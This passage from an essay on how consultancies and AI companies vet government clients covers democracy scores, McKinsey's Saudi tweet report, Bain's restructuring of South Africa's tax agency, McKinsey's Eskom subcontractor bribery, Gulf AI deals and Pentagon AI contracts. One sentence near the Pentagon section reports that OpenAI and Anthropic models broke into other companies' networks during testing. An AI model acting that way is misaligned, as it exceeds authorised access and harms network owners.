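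None of these clients is a defence, intelligence, justice or police body, so the rule permits them all. China shows how much depends on what counts as a state institution. In 2024 Bob Sternfels, McKinsey's managing partner, denied to Congress that the firm had worked for China's central government. Republican lawmakers accused the firm of misrepresenting its record, because the filings showed that its Shanghai office had earned significant revenue from state-owned companies. The central government owns Sinopec, so the dispute is mostly about whether a state-owned company is part of the state. Sternfels's statement can be accurate about ministries and still leave out much of how the Chinese state runs its economy.

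There is a good case for serving economic bodies in undemocratic countries. People there need power stations and hospitals as much as anyone else does, and a supplier that refused to work with any state-owned company would have to leave whole economies. But economic and security work are harder to separate than the rule assumes. A company that advises Neom is not working for the police, though the project relied on them. Neom needed land where members of the Huwaitat tribe lived, and in April 2020 Saudi security forces killed Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti, who had publicly refused to leave. The Saudi authorities say he fired first.

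Outsiders cannot easily check how McKinsey applies its screen. Garnett Genuis, a Conservative MP, asked Palter which Russian state-owned companies McKinsey had served since Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine. Palter, who said his work was mostly in Canada, didn't know. He also hadn't heard of China Communications Construction Company, which Genuis said was a McKinsey client.

The bar on security bodies in undemocratic countries would also have prevented very few of the scandals listed earlier. South Africa scored above seven throughout the years when McKinsey and Bain worked there, and Australia scored close to nine. Angola was authoritarian, but BCG's clients there were the economy ministry and the central bank. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation was not a government body. Only the Russian arms group Rostec might have been barred, depending on whether a state-owned weapons maker counts as a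 defence institution. McKinsey's separate ban on opioid work would now exclude Purdue. Several of these cases involved bribery or leaked secrets, which screening by country score could not have caught.

### How AI companies screen states

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where customers may use their models. In 2025 both lists included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but left out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Both also left out Hong Kong, although its democracy score of 5.03 is more than twice Saudi Arabia's. The lists follow American sanctions and security worries about China far more closely than they follow levels of democracy.

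The companies' country lists also mainly restrict the public. A student in Hong Kong cannot open an account, while a government in the Gulf can negotiate a contract with a company's senior staff. A rule meant to prevent repression would do roughly the reverse, leaving ordinary people with access and requiring the closest scrutiny of the state. The companies have other reasons for their lists, including legal risk and the fear that Chinese rivals will copy their models, so this criticism applies only to relying on the lists as a human-rights safeguard.

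OpenAI has made democracy part of its sales pitch. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, in coordination with the US government. It presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defined partly as AI that governments should not use to amass control. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, an authoritarian state that scored zero for elections and pluralism in the 2024 index.

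Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi, to be built by G42 and operated by OpenAI and Oracle. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. G42 would pass an institution test like McKinsey's because it is a company. But its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, and the test would not cover that role.

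On 2 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi after meeting its crown prince (*Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, The National, 2026). They cover government services, energy, investment and education. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the sovereign investor Mubadala will be among the users. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing joining OpenAI's next financing round, of $20 billion to $30 billion (*OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, Lee, 2026).

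OpenAI's deals in Abu Dhabi look a lot like McKinsey's business in the Gulf, with a sovereign fund, energy companies and civilian departments as the clients. McKinsey's rule would allow all of them. The first pilot is about as harmless as government work gets. The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) describes a system that helps check food imports against regulations and leaves the final decision to officials. But the pilot is part of a wider plan for "machine-readable" government, and software that checks applications from food importers could probably be adapted to check those from newspapers or charities.

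Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025 with the crown prince as chairman. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Amazon's cloud business announced deals with it within days, and that November xAI agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data centre with it. *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026) reports that Aramco completed its purchase of 49 per cent of Humain on 1 November 2026, leaving the sovereign fund with 51 per cent. Humain aims to have three gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 and is developing an Arabic language model called ALLaM.

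McKinsey's rule therefore permits work for both of Humain's owners. The company was set up to supply AI across the kingdom. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes its partnership with the communications ministry to develop AI infrastructure and "specialized studies and solutions". An American partner can truthfully report that its customer is a technology company without knowing which departments will use the computing power.

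The US government does some of the screening for these deals, because the most advanced chips need an export licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, or their equivalent, to both G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. The government's main concern, a legitimate one, has been that the chips or the technology might reach China, so a licence is not evidence that anyone examined what the Saudi interior ministry might do with the computing power.

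Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that these states will build AI capacity anyway, and that the United States keeps more influence if they build it with American chips and models than with Chinese ones. This is a reasonable foreign policy argument, and it would justify calling the programme "American AI" or "allied AI". But "democratic" implies that the customer is democratic, which the index contradicts.

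### Country rules and institution rules

A rule that screens clients by country is easy to apply because nobody at the firm has to judge whether a particular general is trustworthy. It is also hard to argue around, since a partner who wants the fee cannot reclassify Saudi Arabia as a democracy. But it treats the health ministry and the secret police alike.

An institution rule avoids that problem by excluding the bodies most likely to hurt people. It works better for consulting advice than for AI. A plan to reorganise a customs service is of little use to an intelligence agency, so it matters which of them hired the consultants. But a general-purpose model can serve both, and a national data centre can serve every department. A supplier that screens only the body signing the contract could therefore end up supplying the bodies it meant to refuse.

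For this reason AI companies need the country test more than consultancies do, at least for data centres and models that customers run themselves. Under one workable version, companies would give the public access almost everywhere. In undemocratic states, they would accept civilian contracts only for services they host and can switch off, and they would not build shared national systems. This would rule out Stargate UAE in its present form. OpenAI would no doubt answer that a Chinese supplier would take its place. That might happen, although the Emirates wanted American chips badly enough to accept American conditions.

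People who think elected governments should decide these questions can accept much of this. Their argument depends on voters being able to remove a government, and nobody in Saudi Arabia or the Emirates can vote out the rulers. They would object more strongly to a supplier refusing a sale that its own government had approved, but an export licence permits a company to sell without requiring it to, so declining a Gulf contract does not override anyone's vote.

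### When the supplier's own government changes

Country rules mostly concern foreign clients, but the index also covers the United States, where McKinsey and the leading American AI companies have their most important government clients. EIU cut the US score by 0.2 points in 2025. Its reasons included the use of troops in domestic law enforcement, pressure on the media, and the president's use of the Justice Department against his opponents. The score would have to fall another 1.65 points to go below six, which would take more than eight years at that pace. EIU thinks this is unlikely in the near term but is watching for it.

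V-Dem's assessment is far more negative. The Tyee's *How Canada Democracy Stacks Up Globally* (2026) quotes V-Dem's finding that the American decline in 2025 was the largest in any year since its data begin in 1789. Both indexes describe the same year, so a supplier that relies on only one should at least be able to explain its choice.

A fixed cut-off is also slow to catch a gradual decline. Hungary's score fell from 7.53 in 2006 to 6.58 in 2025 but never dropped below 6.5, so McKinsey could have advised the Hungarian interior ministry throughout that period under Palter's cut-off. A second trigger would help, such as a review of all security work whenever a country's score falls by half a point within ten years. Hungary would have triggered a review by 2012, and the United States, whose score fell by 0.4 between 2015 and 2025, would have narrowly avoided one in 2025.

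The AI companies rely on the US government to identify the states that nobody should supply, so their approach cannot identify the US government itself as a client to avoid. Anthropic's two limits on military use are an attempt to fill this gap, but they restrict what the customer does without screening the customer.

A supplier could screen individual agencies at home without judging American democracy. EIU notes that courts have repeatedly ordered Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Justice Department to correct errors that denied people their legal rights. In any country with independent courts, a company could refuse new work for an agency that judges have repeatedly found to be breaking the law in the area the work concerns. This rule would rely on courts, whose findings everyone in the argument accepts, including those who think elected governments should decide. It would be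 slow, because court cases take years, and it would miss secret abuses. Where the government had captured the courts, the rule would not work and a supplier would have to use the country score instead.

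## Judging the job and what it could be used for

A firm can choose its clients carefully and still do harmful work for them. In 2016 a McKinsey analyst summarised Saudi tweets about spending cuts, and in 2015 Bain began advising a democracy's tax agency. Screening the client probably wouldn't have stopped either job, so a reviewer would have had to consider the end use, meaning what the client does with the work.

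### McKinsey's report on Saudi tweets

The McKinsey slides are public because Omar Abdulaziz, one of the critics they name, sued the firm and attached them to his *Complaint* (2021). Abdulaziz is a Saudi dissident who moved to Canada as a student in 2009 and later won asylum there. The slides' stated aim was to "gauge citizen sentiment" about austerity measures the Saudi government had just announced. Press accounts dated the report to 2015, but the tweets in it run from 27 September to 27 October 2016.

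Most of the report could pass for market research. The analyst counted more than 20,000 tweets about austerity and classed 22 per cent as negative and 74 per cent as neutral. A cut in university allowances drew the most comment, followed by new highway fees. A later slide on "major influencers" gives three people's names, their follower counts and a sample tweet from each. It describes Abdulaziz as having "a multitude of negative tweets" on austerity and the royal decrees.

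Kennedy's *Tom Friedman, MBS and a McKinsey metaphor gone horribly wrong* quotes the New York Times on what happened to the three critics. The human rights group ALQST said the authorities arrested the writer Khalid al-Alkami. Abdulaziz said officials had imprisoned two of his brothers and hacked his phone, and a researcher at Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware, supported his claims. The third critic was an anonymous user called Ahmad, whose account disappeared. Abdulaziz's complaint alleges that the authorities imprisoned a fourth man, Aesa al-Nukhifi, in March 2017. The analyst had only quoted his tweet as an example of negative feeling.

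McKinsey replied that no Saudi authority had ever commissioned it to identify critics and that it had not prepared the document for any government body. It described the slides as a brief overview of public information whose "intended primary audience was internal". It said it had seen no evidence of misuse and was investigating who had received the document. Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked for the results of that investigation and a list of any Saudi officials who had obtained the slides, according to *Warren Examines McKinsey & Company's Services to Saudi Government* (2018) from her office. Abdulaziz believes McKinsey never answered her.

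McKinsey's account may well be true. All three critics had more than 140,000 followers, so Saudi officials could have found them without help. The complaint itself describes a Saudi recruit inside Twitter who looked up the private data of nearly 6,000 users in 2015. Nobody has shown that the slides caused the arrests. But a ranking of critics by influence would have been useful to anyone deciding whom to silence first, and McKinsey didn't need to produce one.

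A reviewer in 2016 could have read in the US State Department's public human rights report for 2014 that Saudi authorities were detaining and prosecuting activists and reformists. The reviewer would also have known how close McKinsey was to the government. Brookings' *Saudi Arabia's McKinsey reshuffle* traces the kingdom's new economic direction to one of the firm's reports. An analyst in the Saudi office was therefore recording opposition to a programme that their own firm had helped inspire, in a place where documents could easily reach officials.

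The danger would have been clear to anyone who asked what would happen to the people named in the slides if their government read them. The slides could have measured public sentiment just as well without names, so the remedy was to delete one slide and make the quoted tweets untraceable.

McKinsey may have had nobody in a position to ask what this document could be used for, because its screening applies to projects and it says this was not a client project. A firm with a large office in a repressive state would need to ask that question about internal documents too, at least when they name private individuals.

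The law did not require McKinsey to ask what its work could be used for. In *Abdulaziz v. McKinsey* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. It ruled that under New York law foreseeable harm does not by itself create a duty of care, even if McKinsey should have known that the Saudi government would target Abdulaziz. At the appeal hearing, his lawyer had compared the firm to a gun shop owner whose customer announces a plan to shoot people, according to Courthouse News. He argued that the owner has no duty to control the customer but can refuse the sale.

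In the gun shop comparison, the seller has heard the buyer's plan, but Abdulaziz had no evidence that McKinsey had heard one. The court's caution is reasonable, because under a wider rule almost anyone harmed by a government could sue its advisers. But it largely leaves firms to judge for themselves how clients might use their work.

### Bain and the South African tax agency

The South African Revenue Service (SARS) was successful when Bain became interested in it. A former employee told the State Capture Commission (2022), a judicial inquiry into corruption under President Jacob Zuma, that an international assessment had ranked SARS among the world's top five revenue authorities in 2013. The inquiry concluded that SARS did not need a management consultancy.

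Vittorio Massone, who ran Bain's South African office, first met Zuma in August 2012 while trying to win government work. The inquiry counted about 17 meetings over the next two years, and Bain counts 12. In October 2013 a go-between introduced Massone to Tom Moyane, who wanted to head SARS. By then Bain had prepared 26 slides, based on public figures, that called for a "profound strategy refresh" of the agency.

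In April 2014, the day after seeing Zuma, Massone emailed a colleague that "Sars is aa go, right after the elections". The Nugent Commission inferred that Zuma had assured Massone that Moyane would get the job and Bain would get the work (*Final report of the Nugent Inquiry into Tax Administration and Governance*, 2018). Zuma and Moyane have denied wrongdoing (Creamer Media, *Bain locked in legal battle over decade-long South African ban*, 2025).

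In June, Bain presented Moyane with a plan for his first 100 days. One slide advised him to "identify individuals to neutralize" among those who might hamper change. Moyane later said he had not meant to neutralise anybody, and Bain's general counsel offered a harmless reading of the word, but neither inquiry believed them. Later that month Bain discussed a new organisation chart with Moyane, although it had not yet spoken to anyone at SARS about how the agency worked.

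Moyane took office that year, and on 1 December the agency's powerful chief operating officer, Barry Hore, resigned. Two days later Massone wrote to a colleague, "Now I'm scared by Tom". SARS invited five consultancies to bid on 11 December, and Bain had finished its pricing by the next day. Bain offered to do the first phase at half its usual rates, for R2.38 million, and then received a second phase worth about R164 million without competing for it.

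The restructuring split up teams that had handled cases from start to finish. The Large Business Centre had given each big company one place to deal with all its taxes, but the new structure moved the centre's lawyers and auditors to separate divisions. The unit that investigated organised crime and the unit for sensitive and high-profile taxpayers both disappeared. A SARS employee said that approvals for legal action, which had taken a day or two, could now take many months. The Nugent Commission reported that customs inspections took 23 days in 2018, up from two in 2013.

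The agency also repeatedly missed its revenue targets under Moyane, according to Fin24's *Moyane 'seized control of SARS as if it was his to have'*. The economy explains some of the shortfall, but a SARS official told the Nugent Commission that weaker tax compliance also had a massive effect. The commission called the episode a "premeditated offensive" against SARS, in which Moyane wanted control and Bain wanted money.

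Bain & Company (2018) answered that it had been an "unwitting participant" and had no motive to damage SARS. It admitted it had overstated the case for change and should have walked away when Moyane replaced its proposed structure with his own. In a later point-by-point defence, it also conceded that Massone had advance notice of the tender and that a partner had drafted a version of the request for bids. It said that, as far as it knew, SARS never used the draft, and called such mistakes "embarrassing, but not unlawful". It repaid its fees with interest, but South Africa later banned it from public contracts.

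Bain's denial that it meant to wreck the agency is plausible, since the Nugent Commission thought the firm was after money. But its claim that it acted unwittingly is much harder to accept, because Massone wrote in an email about being scared of Moyane before Bain had bid.

A reviewer at Bain would have had several reasons for concern before the contract began. SARS had an excellent reputation, and Bain had never worked for a tax authority in Africa. The firm had planned the restructuring for Moyane before he worked at the agency. Some colleagues were already uneasy about the go-between. The finance director of Bain's London office wrote that "This whole situation seems very dodgy", according to Daily Maverick (2023). Bain has since said that proper checks on Moyane might have revealed his political agenda. Even without those checks, it would have been enough to ask which problem at SARS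 the restructuring was supposed to solve, and who at SARS agreed that the problem existed.

### A way to judge end uses

Before approving a job, a reviewer can list what the client might foreseeably do with the finished work, including uses the client hasn't mentioned. Somebody can misuse almost anything, so a use has to be more than imaginable to count as foreseeable. A fair test is whether this client, or one much like it, has already done such a thing, or whether the plan itself describes it. The Saudi government, for example, had a record of detaining critics, and Bain's own slides described sidelining officials.

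The reviewer then names the people who could be harmed, as specifically as possible. Bain already had a different check, the "sunshine test", which is a judgement of how something would look if it became public. Its marketing head, Wendy Miller, asked whether the arrangement with the go-between would pass. The test might have kept Bain out of the SARS scandal if the firm had acted on it. But it only covers embarrassment to the firm, and an analyst summarising public tweets for colleagues may have seen nothing embarrassing in the work. Anyone asked to list the people at risk would have had to write down the three names on the slide.

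Finally, the reviewer asks whether the harm depends on the client acting in bad faith by using the work for something other than its stated purpose. If it does, the reviewer can look at the client's record and decide how far to trust it. If the work would cause harm even when used as stated, the client's assurances offer little protection, and the firm has to change the work or refuse it. The table applies this question to the two cases and to two milder ones.

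| Job | Foreseeable harm | Who could be harmed | Does it need bad faith? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's Saudi report | Officials use the names to find critics | The people named, and their families | No, because detaining critics was already normal practice |
| Bain's SARS restructuring | The new commissioner removes officials and breaks up investigative teams | SARS staff, and everyone who relies on tax revenue | Only partly, because splitting up the teams could slow decisions under any commissioner |
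| A plan for hospital shifts | The ministry leaves wards short of staff | Patients and nurses | No, but the harm is visible and the ministry can reverse it |
| Software that checks food imports in Abu Dhabi | Officials adapt it to screen newspapers or charities | Applicants for permits | Yes, because it would need a new purpose |

The SARS answer is the most debatable. Massone told the Nugent Commission that the new structure would have worked if the divisions had cooperated, and the commission accepted that specialists could be effective in it. The commission blamed the lack of consultation, which left nobody with a clear account of what had been wrong with the old structure. If Massone is right, Moyane caused most of the damage. Even then the job looks unsafe, because the plan relied on the divisions cooperating while advising Moyane, the new boss, to neutralise opponents.

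The method doesn't require a firm to refuse every job with a possible victim. For the Saudi report, it would have required deleting some names. Bain could have offered to spend a few weeks finding out whether SARS needed restructuring, under a contract that barred it from any later phase. The method is still open to the objection that it looks easy only in hindsight, since most jobs have some conceivable victim and a firm that took every possibility seriously would do very little government work.

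Another objection is that elected governments should decide such matters. On this view, a consultant who turned down the work would have been second-guessing President Zuma, whose party South Africans had elected and who was entitled to choose the head of SARS. But the Nugent Commission found that Moyane had concealed his dealings with Bain from the finance minister, and that the agency's procurement committees didn't know about them either. A reviewer who had insisted on telling the minister would have strengthened the elected government's control over SARS.

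### Reviewing a contract for "military advantage"

The method assumes that a reviewer can picture the finished work, which is much harder with the contracts that the Pentagon gave four AI companies in July 2025. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The possible applications included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". All four contracts mention refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

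Officials presented this breadth as the purpose of the programme. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's AI office said the contracts would broaden the department's experience with the most advanced AI and help the companies understand national security needs. The office wanted AI agents "across a variety of mission areas". Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* reports that it also opened the models to the defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff for general use. Anthropic described its own two-year agreement almost as broadly, as prototyping capabilities that "advance U.S. national security".

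Critics saw the same breadth as a sign of how deeply the companies were involved in military work. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and warfare at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She thought this cast doubt on the limits the companies say they place on military use. OpenAI replied that its tools support legitimate work such as cyber defence and refuse requests that go beyond its published limits. Vivian Dong, of the group that helped Biddle sue for the records, argued that the public deserves to know how the Pentagon uses the technology and under what constraints.

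The officials are right that nobody can list the uses of a new technology before trying it, and a prototype contract exists to find them. Goodfriend's description also goes somewhat further than the contract language that Biddle quotes, which mentions warfighting and autonomous systems but not targeting or killing. But her reading turned out to be fairly accurate. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. A company that agreed to improve "military advantage" had no good reason to be surprised by this use.

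Such a contract has no single task to assess, so a reviewer has to judge classes of use. The table sketches how that might look for wording as broad as the Pentagon's.

| Class of use | Who could be harmed | What the harm would take |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and summarising office documents | Few people outside the department | A serious error or leak |
| Supplies and maintenance | Soldiers who depend on the equipment | An error that nobody catches |
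| Cyber defence | Owners of other networks | Turning the same skills to attack |
| Analysing foreign intelligence | People whom the analysis wrongly identifies as threats | An error, or pressure to find threats |
| Analysing data about the country's own residents | Critics, minorities and anyone under suspicion | No bad faith, if the law allows it |
| Suggesting targets | Civilians near the target | An error, or a hurried human check |
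| Weapons that attack without human approval | Civilians and friendly troops | An error alone |

Bad faith matters less here than it did in the consulting cases. People can catch a mistake in a consultant's advice before anyone acts on it, but a model can make the same mistake thousands of times, and an honest officer in a hurry may act on it. It is therefore more useful for an AI company to ask whether harm would require bad faith or only a mistake. Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, cover two kinds of use where a mistake or a permissive law would be enough to cause harm.

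This kind of review is also useful to a company that thinks a democracy's armed forces should have whatever the law allows. Such a company might accept every class in the table. It would still learn that it was supplying a targeting tool, which needs different testing from a tool that summarises memos, and it could tell the Pentagon where the model is unreliable. It could also accept some classes immediately and hold back others until the tests were done, although the Pentagon might prefer a competitor that set no such conditions.

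A single review at signing would not be enough, because the contracts grew. Biddle found that later versions added items to what the Pentagon was buying, and the government blacked out the descriptions. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract allowed the company to send engineers to support combat commands. Bain's cheap first phase of work at SARS also led to a second one about seventy times larger. AI companies should review each amendment that adds a class of use, and be able to decline the addition while keeping the rest of the contract.

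Under the contracts, the companies are also expected to forecast the risks of their own models. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called this a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment. She pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. Her objection applies equally to Bain, where the man who wanted the SARS contract also ran the office that should have questioned it. The AI companies' engineers probably know best how their models fail, so an independent assessor would need their help. But nobody whose pay or bonus depends on the contract should decide which classes of use to accept.

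## Checking subcontractors, resellers and owners

A supplier can know its client and the job well but know very little about the go-betweens, meaning the subcontractors, local partners or resellers between it and the client. A go-between introduced Bain to Tom Moyane, for example. McKinsey relied on local partners at two South African state companies, the electricity supplier Eskom and Transnet, which runs ports, railways and pipelines. Those local partners spent part of their fees on bribes, and a senior partner at McKinsey knew it.

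### The partner Transnet suggested

South African state companies expected big consultancies to share contracts with black-owned local businesses, a policy meant to undo apartheid's exclusion of black people from the economy. McKinsey's chances of winning work at Transnet therefore depended partly on having a suitable partner. Transnet would pay each firm its share of the fee directly.

According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. McKinsey and Company Africa (Pty) Ltd* (2024), a Transnet board member suggested a partner company in 2012 to Vikas Sagar, a McKinsey senior partner and an old acquaintance. Sagar met the company's representatives at a restaurant and then encouraged his colleagues to choose it. The board member also introduced Sagar to someone with no apparent connection to Transnet, who would carry messages between them. Prosecutors did not name the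 companies, but the events match Regiments Capital and its offshoot, Trillian.

The State Capture Commission's *The Capture of Eskom* records testimony from a McKinsey partner that Anoj Singh, Transnet's finance chief, suggested Regiments after McKinsey's first choice fell through. Singh eventually told the commission that recommending Regiments again at Eskom would have been "a normal thing to happen". Clients often recommend partners because they know the local firms, but an official who does so may also expect something in return.

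A banker testified that two Regiments directors told him Regiments would earn 30 per cent of a project's revenue and pass 30 per cent of that, about 9 per cent of the total, to Salim Essa. Essa was an associate of the Guptas, a business family close to President Zuma. Mosilo Mothepu, a former Regiments employee, said the firm had struggled to win government contracts until Essa began helping it. McKinsey and Regiments then won seven Transnet contracts without competition in eighteen months. Regiments' share of the fees rose while its share of the work fell, and by February 2014 Sagar was circulating a split close to half and half.

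### Work that started before the answers came

In 2015 Singh and Transnet's chief executive, Brian Molefe, moved to the same posts at Eskom. Regiments had approached Eskom a year earlier, when someone else was finance director. She thought the firm was too expensive and was offering work that Eskom's own staff could do, so it got only a R1 million desk study. Eskom suspended her in March 2015 on grounds that the commission called spurious.

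McKinsey then negotiated two contracts with Eskom, a planning job worth about R100 million and a much larger turnaround programme. Eskom's acceptance letter for the planning job added a condition that McKinsey pass 30 per cent of the contract to a black-owned supplier. McKinsey used Regiments without signing a subcontract. Meanwhile Eric Wood, who led Regiments' consulting arm, was moving his team to Trillian, a new company in which Essa held 60 per cent.

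| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16–18 November 2015 | Trillian's staff ask Sagar for proof of an equal fee split, and he sends a spreadsheet showing nearly that |
| December 2015 | McKinsey starts working alongside Trillian at Eskom |
| 3 February 2016 | Trillian sends Eskom a R30.6 million invoice for the planning job |
| 9 February | Sagar writes to Eskom that Trillian is McKinsey's subcontractor |
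| 25 February | McKinsey writes to Eskom that it cannot begin a relationship with Trillian until its checks are complete |
| 30 March | McKinsey tells Eskom that it has rejected Trillian |
| About 14 April | Eskom pays Trillian's invoice |
| June | Eskom cancels the turnaround programme, on which McKinsey and Trillian have kept working side by side |
| August 2016 – February 2017 | Eskom pays Trillian about R565 million more |

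The November request included the line "Salim needs this in advance of setting up a meeting" with someone called Brian, whom the commission took to be Molefe. The commission concluded that Sagar already knew Essa was behind Trillian. Yet in February McKinsey's risk staff were still asking Trillian to name its ultimate owners, although the answer was in the inbox of a senior partner at their own firm.

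In his letter of 9 February, Sagar told Eskom that it could pay Trillian directly if McKinsey first confirmed in writing that it was satisfied with the work and that the amount was correct. McKinsey never gave that confirmation. But Sagar also falsely stated in the letter that McKinsey had subcontracted part of the job to Trillian. Anyone at Eskom who wanted to pay Trillian now had a document on McKinsey's letterhead describing it as a legitimate subcontractor.

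In its letter of 25 February, McKinsey sensibly asked who Trillian's shareholders, ultimate owners, related companies and key managers were, and whether Trillian could do work "commensurate with the share of fees earned". Trillian missed the deadlines. McKinsey's global risk committee then decided that it knew too little about Trillian's ownership and governance, and turned the company down despite the money at stake. Mothepu testified that Singh begged McKinsey to reconsider, but Singh denied this.

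The committee made the right decision, but by then Trillian had been on site for months and Eskom was willing to pay the firm without McKinsey's approval. McKinsey could still have withdrawn its own staff until Trillian left, but it stayed, which let Trillian keep looking like its partner.

### Where the accounts differ

McKinsey (2017) published its findings after a four-month investigation that collected 2.4 million emails and included more than 60 interviews. It admitted that it should not have worked alongside Trillian before completing its checks. It called the February letter inaccurate and "insufficiently reviewed", but found no bad faith in it. It denied bribery and said it had never paid Trillian or signed a contract with it.

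Seven years later, its South African subsidiary admitted that it had agreed, through Sagar, to bribe officials at both state companies between 2012 and 2016, according to the US Department of Justice's *McKinsey & Company Africa to Pay Over $122M*. The admission was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend criminal charges while a company pays and reforms. Sagar had pleaded guilty in December 2022.

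McKinsey's 2017 statement that it never paid Trillian can be true, because Eskom paid Trillian directly. But the firm had also denied making indirect payments to win contracts, and that denial was wrong. US prosecutors treated both local companies as agents of McKinsey's subsidiary, which knew through Sagar that part of their fees would go to officials. Because the clients paid the local companies directly, an auditor looking only at McKinsey's books would not have seen those payments.

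McKinsey (2024) blames Sagar, saying he hid his conduct from the firm and then tried to cover it up. The US case partly supports this. Prosecutors said Sagar did not tell other McKinsey staff who worked on the contracts about the scheme, and they credited the firm with reporting that he had deleted documents. The South African commission was harsher. It described blatant collusion between Eskom executives and outsiders at both Trillian and McKinsey, and thought McKinsey had been eager to keep working with Wood's team.

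The concealment explains how McKinsey's investigators could have missed the bribes in 2017, but not why nobody stopped the work in 2015, when a company that had not yet answered basic questions was already sharing the job.

### What to ask a go-between

A supplier first needs to identify a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or profits from it, regardless of whose name is on the register. McKinsey asked Trillian for this information. But at Regiments, Essa appears in the evidence as a "business development partner" taking a cut of the fees, so a shareholder list might not have included him. A supplier also needs to know whom the go-between pays for introductions.

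It should then find out whether the company can do the work. The Trillian subsidiary that sent the R30.6 million invoice had two employees, and neither had done billable work for Eskom that January or February. Seven people presented as Trillian staff on the turnaround programme came from a Gupta-owned company. Trillian also charged R100 million for work at one power station. Its technical expert there stayed less than a month, and the senior site manager never saw another of the people Trillian said were working there.

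Alexander Weiss, the senior partner who co-led McKinsey's Eskom team, said he had understood Trillian to be a real company that would need subcontractors while it grew. His point is fair, because the empowerment policy is partly meant to help young firms grow, and a test based only on size would exclude them. A better test is whether the company can name the people who will do the work and say what each will contribute.

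A subcontractor's fee should match what it contributes. A young partner might reasonably receive somewhat more than its work is worth while it learns, but Regiments' share went up as it did less. McKinsey could have seen that in its own project records without knowing about any bribes, and should have asked for a written explanation.

Finally, work has to stop until the answers arrive. McKinsey set deadlines for Trillian, but for weeks Trillian faced no consequences for missing them. Stopping has serious drawbacks when a client is in trouble, as Eskom was, and McKinsey said it had started too quickly because it was eager to help. It could have kept a list of local firms it had already checked, which is roughly what it later promised to do. None of this works if the partner who wants the contract also collects the answers, so the risk staff should get the documents directly from the go-between.

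### What each layer hides from a model's maker

AI companies also reach governments through other companies. A ministry can use a model through a cloud provider, which rents out computing power and offers models from several makers. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Amazon hosts and manages Claude on its Bedrock service, and Google does the same on Vertex. Anthropic states in an archived version of the terms that it is not responsible for those platforms. According to ConductAtlas' *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy*, a tracker's summary of Amazon's terms, Bedrock customers must follow each model maker's usage policy.

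The ministry is therefore bound by Anthropic's rules, but its account is with Amazon. Anthropic probably has to rely on Amazon to know who the customer is and to notice suspicious use. Many customers like this arrangement for good reasons. A hospital may not want the model's maker to have access to its patients' records, and a government may feel the same about its files.

Anthropic's terms for US government customers who buy through a reseller require them to follow its usage policy and its list of supported countries, and to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. This gives Anthropic a right to ask questions, which is more than McKinsey had over Trillian. But Anthropic may not know what the reseller charged or how it won the sale, which is where a payment like Essa's would be hidden. There seems to be no public evidence of a reseller bribing officials to sell an AI model, although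 the market is young and the sums are growing.

A defence integrator such as Palantir hides the end use, the most important thing to know. It combines a model with the customer's data inside its own software, as it does in the Maven system. The model might receive a paragraph and an instruction to summarise it, with nothing to indicate whether the summary will help someone order spare parts or choose a target. On a secret network, the model's maker may not see even that request. There can also be more than one intermediary, as when Anthropic offered Claude to defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, with both companies between it and the officer using the model.

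The checks on Trillian need some changes to suit such companies. Palantir can clearly do the work, and its ownership is known, so a model's maker mainly needs to learn which agency is using the model and for what class of task. Its contracts could require integrators to name each government customer, report new classes of use, and suspend a customer when asked. For secret work, the integrator could give this information to a few of the maker's staff who have security clearance.

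Someone who thinks elected governments should decide how to use AI can support most of these conditions, since checking who the customer is doesn't overrule its decisions. The power to suspend service is harder to accept, because an army cannot depend on software that a private company may switch off mid-operation. A notice period would partly address that objection.

National data centres need the same check on the local partner. At G42 it would have turned up the chairman's government security post.

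### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025 Anthropic began screening customers by who owns them. It already barred users in unsupported countries such as China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to organisations controlled by companies in those countries, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

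Anthropic argued that the law in such countries can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared that these companies would use Claude to improve rival models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue from the rule in the hundreds of millions.

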